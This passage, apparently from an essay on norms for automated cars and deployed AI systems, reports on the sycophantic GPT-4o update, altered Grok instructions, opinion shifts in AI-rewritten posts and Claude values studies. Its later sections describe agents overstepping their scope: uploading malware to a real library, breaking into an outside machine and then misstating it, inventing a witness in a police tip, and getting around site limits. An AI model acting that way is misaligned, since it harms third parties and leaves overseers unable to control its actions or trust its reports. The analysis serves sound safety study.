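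Yang and colleagues put these principles into prompts for five language models and tested the models on recorded moments from the games. With a plain description of the task, the models either took more risks than people or became too hesitant. A prompt to put safety first made them overly cautious. When given the three principles, three of the models had a lower estimated risk of collision than people and still crossed first about as often.

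Language models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small programs to imitate one of them and had people play against these programs. When people played against the program based on the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the program based on the plain description. That score was also 43% higher than pairs of people had achieved in the original games, but only 12% higher than with the program based on the simple safety prompt.

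The scoring rule probably explains much of the larger differences, because one collision takes 250 points from the pair. Suppose 10% of games end in a collision and the pair earns 140 points in each of the others. The average is then 101 points, and eliminating collisions would raise it by 39% even if manners didn't improve. The 12% advantage over the safety prompt is therefore a better estimate of what the three principles add to ordinary caution.

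Imitating people directly worked less well. Programs trained only on the best human games did worse than programs trained on a wider range of games. Yang and colleagues think this is because the best games contained no examples of recovering from a bad start. Maini and colleagues explained the failure of their strictest text filter in a similar way. This is a reason for developers to state norms explicitly instead of hoping a car will learn them from recordings of good drivers.

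But the experiment may not have identified social norms in Bicchieri's sense. Yang and colleagues worked out the principles from scores, not from what players expected of one another or thought they ought to do. A keyboard game also leaves out eye contact, children and the fear of injury. On a real street, some players might have stepped back no matter how many points they lost by waiting.

The third principle is the most troubling to apply on a street. Even when the car and the pedestrian had equal starting positions and speeds, the car went first more often, apparently because the pedestrian had more to lose. A program that takes this pattern as a norm learns that vulnerable people should give way. The pattern may describe how people often behave, but many traffic laws give pedestrians priority at crossings because they are vulnerable.

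Automated cars could strengthen the custom of pedestrians waiting for cars. Gilbert (2021) notes in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that the idea of jaywalking appeared only after cars had changed how people used roads, and he expects self-driving cars to change roads again. Atlanta's schools have already urged bus drivers to be extra careful when they see a Waymo car near a stop. If pedestrians also learn to wait for automated cars, recordings of them waiting could enter the training data for the next version, which would then treat their caution as the local norm.

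## Deployed language models and agents

Waymo needed 13 days to repair about 3,000 cars, but a chatbot's developer can change, in about a day, the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. The developer can do this by altering the model's training, its instructions or the software around it. Three of these changes went wrong publicly in 2025, and OpenAI and xAI, which had made them, explained what they had changed.

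### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company had tried to make better use of feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

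OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI traced the failure to the reward signals it used in reinforcement learning. These signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weight of each signal influences what the model learns. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

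Changing only the weight given to each score can make a flattering answer beat an honest one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan, and the developer scores answers for quality and for the user's approval. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If quality counts for 70%, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8.

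OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no weights and described no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the new signal is a likely but unproven cause.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, if people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably also reward it during a trial.

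On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI had kept the old version, restoring it was much easier than retraining the model. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavior problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

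ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI conceded that a single default could not suit them all. But letting users choose their own would not have solved this problem, because the person who asked for affirmations about hunger got what they requested. ChatGPT still broke a norm that most people would expect anyone to follow when talking to someone with an eating disorder.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A later study by Anthropic supports the idea that immediate approval is a poor guide. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that Anthropic analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for answers that could undermine people's judgment. For example, Claude might agree that a user's partner is manipulative without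 asking further questions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and milder problems occurred in about one in 50 to one in 70. Users initially rated such conversations positively. The study measured the potential for harm, so it does not show how many people were harmed.

### Changed instructions for Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began responding to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions early that morning without authorization, so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require reviews of any changes to them and monitor its answers around the clock.

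Grok had responded strongly to the new instruction, as a business would normally want. It also applied the instruction where it was irrelevant, much as models in the *NormAd* test applied etiquette rules to stories that the rules did not cover. But the main failure was that xAI did not adequately control who could steer the model. Hoscilowicz's distinction between authorized and unauthorized steerability applies to a company's own staff as well as to outside attackers.

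On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software that supplied Grok's instructions, which had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions, and that those lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of rejecting them. The company removed the old code and apologized.

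Matching the tone of a conversation is usually good manners, both for a person joining a new group and for the assistant in Maria's family's bakery. But an assistant instructed to match the tone of a thread full of extremists will produce extremist replies. This is a practical reason to set an "acceptable range" around steerable models, as Sorensen and colleagues propose.

xAI also said that the underlying language model was not the cause. That is only partly convincing. The instructions explain why Grok's behavior changed that day, but a model with more resistance to such content might have kept a blunt, engaging tone without praising Hitler.

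### Shifts in the stance of rewritten posts

The problem with Grok's posts in July 2025 was obvious to anyone who read them, but a small shift in the same direction across millions of posts would be much harder to notice. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in the text that models write on people's behalf. The team, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, presented the study at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*.

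Nine models received human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics. Their instructions were to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). If a post scored 0.6 before the rewrite and 0.7 afterwards, the model had shifted it by 0.1.

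All the models shifted posts, mostly in similar directions, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear effect. They tended to move posts toward gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty. The opinions that models gave when asked directly predicted these shifts only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a favorable opinion but made other people's posts less favorable, which a tester who only asked for their views would have missed.

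Tsirtsis and colleagues also modeled what could happen when people read one another's altered posts. In the simplest version, each person's opinion is a mixture of their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they see, with weight 1 − λ. The AI system turns an opinion x into

m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the position that the system treats as neutral and m is the share of the original opinion that it preserves. If everyone uses the system, is equally stubborn and influences others as much as others influence them, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the average shift from a single rewrite multiplied by

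(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, ν is 0.7 and the average opinion starts at 0.45. One round of rewriting shifts the average post by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.05. The multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, so the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.08, to 0.53, which moves the population from slightly against a policy to slightly in favor.

In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. However, the opinions were artificial, and classifiers rather than people judged the rewritten posts. The study therefore shows how a small bias could grow, but not whether this has changed opinions in any real population.

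The same researchers then examined "Explain this post", a feature on X in which Grok gives background on a post. They recreated it from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Each run produced three claims, and GPT-5.4 judged which side each of the 1,170 claims favored. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time.

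The posts themselves could have caused this difference, if some were easier to support with facts. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each of X's four guidelines removed in turn. One guideline instructed Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives. Using a statistical model, they estimated a gap in support of 24 percentage points with all four guidelines. Removing this one reduced the gap by about 20 points, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Removing any of the others had no comparable effect.

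This is better evidence about a steering input than the companies' accounts of their own failures, because the posts and the model stayed the same while one instruction changed. But it covers only one topic, and the posts date from 2016. It also can't show whether X wanted this result. The guideline does not mention abortion, and its author may not have foreseen its effect on that topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues think current European Union law probably does not require companies to prevent such shifts.

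### Values in ordinary conversations

Developers can also look for patterns in a large sample of everyday use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They excluded those that were mainly factual, which left 308,210. Claude models then labeled the values that each answer expressed, such as "transparency", and the values that users stated openly. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues later used the 3,307 values from this study in their stress test.

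The most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Others depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. In many conversations, the user expressed no values. When users did express them, Claude was supportive about two-thirds of the time. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content. When Claude was supportive, it expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was appropriate or sycophantic. Counting values cannot settle the question, since repeating a user's concern for honesty could be either.

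The values broadly fit Anthropic's aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the study had no comparison model without training toward that aim, so it does not show how much the training contributed. An answer can also express a value without meeting it, for example by calling for accuracy and getting a date wrong. Claude models produced the labels, and they may be biased toward finding helpfulness in Claude's answers.

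The method found rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality" in conversations where users had probably bypassed Claude's safeguards, and the researchers passed these patterns to Anthropic's safety teams. Sometimes the right correction is to stop the user rather than change the model. The Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic banned accounts after Yemeni soldiers used Claude to help design missile-guidance software.

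In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* followed up with an analysis of 309,815 conversations, split about equally among three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers sorted the earlier values into 339 groups and looked for those that tended to appear together. They found four main dimensions, including one from warmth to rigor and another from deference to caution.

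Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models, but only slightly, at 0.24 standard deviations above the average conversation. If the scores follow a bell curve, its typical conversation was more cautious than about 59% of all the conversations. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian, even after controlling for task, topic and the values users expressed. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

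As The Decoder points out, the four dimensions account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after these controls, and a Claude model again assigned the labels. Anthropic also does not know whether the differences between languages come from gaps in its training data or from reasonable adaptation to how people talk. Researchers would need to ask Hindi speakers to learn whether they want the extra warmth.

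Anthropic suggests testing steerability with the same measurements, by changing the training or the system prompt and checking whether the values shift as intended. Developers would learn more from this than from another survey of existing behavior.

### Agents that overstepped their limits

An agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, so its developer needs to know in advance whether it will stay within its authorized scope, meaning the systems and actions its task permits. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within that scope in internal tests. OpenAI had earlier released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but this time a failed test was enough to stop a release. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge how serious the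 failures were.

In Anthropic's best-known case, Claude Mythos 5 had to attack a practice target in a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Mythos 5 concluded that what it saw was simulated and uploaded malicious software to a real public software library. The Harvard Gazette reports that the malicious software was online for less than an hour, and that uploading it arguably broke one of the hard constraints in Claude's constitution.

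At first, Anthropic attributed this and two similar incidents mainly to an operational failure, according to Forkast. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that by September, Anthropic was also criticizing the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Both explanations have some merit. People gave the model a false description of its setting, and a model that distrusted every such description would be useless in real exercises. But the possible harm was serious enough that the model should have paid more attention to signs that the description was wrong. Similarly, if a hospital tells its assistant that only staff can call on a certain line, the assistant should still become suspicious when a caller asks which hospital this is.

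Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which makes it harder to blame the configuration alone.

The fourth case Anthropic found involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally disabled its practice target and tried eight times to end the exercise, but the test gave it no way to do so. It then broke into an outside organization's machine. It considered in only 1% of its recorded reasoning that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it always said the machine was part of the exercise. Giving the model a way to stop would have been simple and might have prevented the attack.

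In all four of Anthropic's cases, the models ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so the incidents don't show what a customer would have encountered. Anthropic says the models in the first three cases had received their normal safety training, so those cases show what that training failed to prevent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described less serious cases on real websites. One model used a security flaw in a university's public analysis tool to finish a calculation after the tool returned an error. Others obtained data without paying the required fee or submitted government forms. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them.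 OpenAI had earlier reported that its own agents interacted with government websites in unintended ways.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a task to practice on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an invented witness who claimed to remember seeing a person near the scene. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. A human temp with the same instructions would have known not to invent a witness in a murder case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect gaps like this in any written instructions.

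In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it expected one more confirmation page and submitted the form several times. More detailed rules would have prevented the false tip but not this mistake, which came from misunderstanding the website.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it trusts its safeguards. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) adds that the company moved some tests offline, restricted its web tools and introduced automatic detection, which blocked all the known cases when Anthropic tested it. Blocking known cases is weak evidence that the system will catch new ones. The company is also revising its training so that models are not rewarded for getting around restrictions. That could address a cause of the behavior, whereas the other measures mainly limit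 the damage.

### Finding and counting failures

Users noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Grok within days because the answers appeared on their own screens or in public. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip on July 18, but the police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing its records for the earlier break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had accessed systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

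Like Waymo's school bus violations, these incidents show that such failures can happen but not how common they are. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate at which the models attack real systems when they can reach them could be higher, because most of the runs may have had no internet access. If only 60 runs had been connected, for example, the rate would have been one in ten.

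The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic later widened its search. A larger search is less likely to miss similar cases, but it makes the failure rate look lower if most of the added transcripts come from tasks where the failure could not occur.

Outsiders depend on the companies for most of this information. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and employees. Anthropic has also let three outside research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this pilot, in which the company collected the data and gave the researchers only aggregate results. The researchers could ask questions that Anthropic had not thought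 of, but couldn't read the conversations to check the answers.
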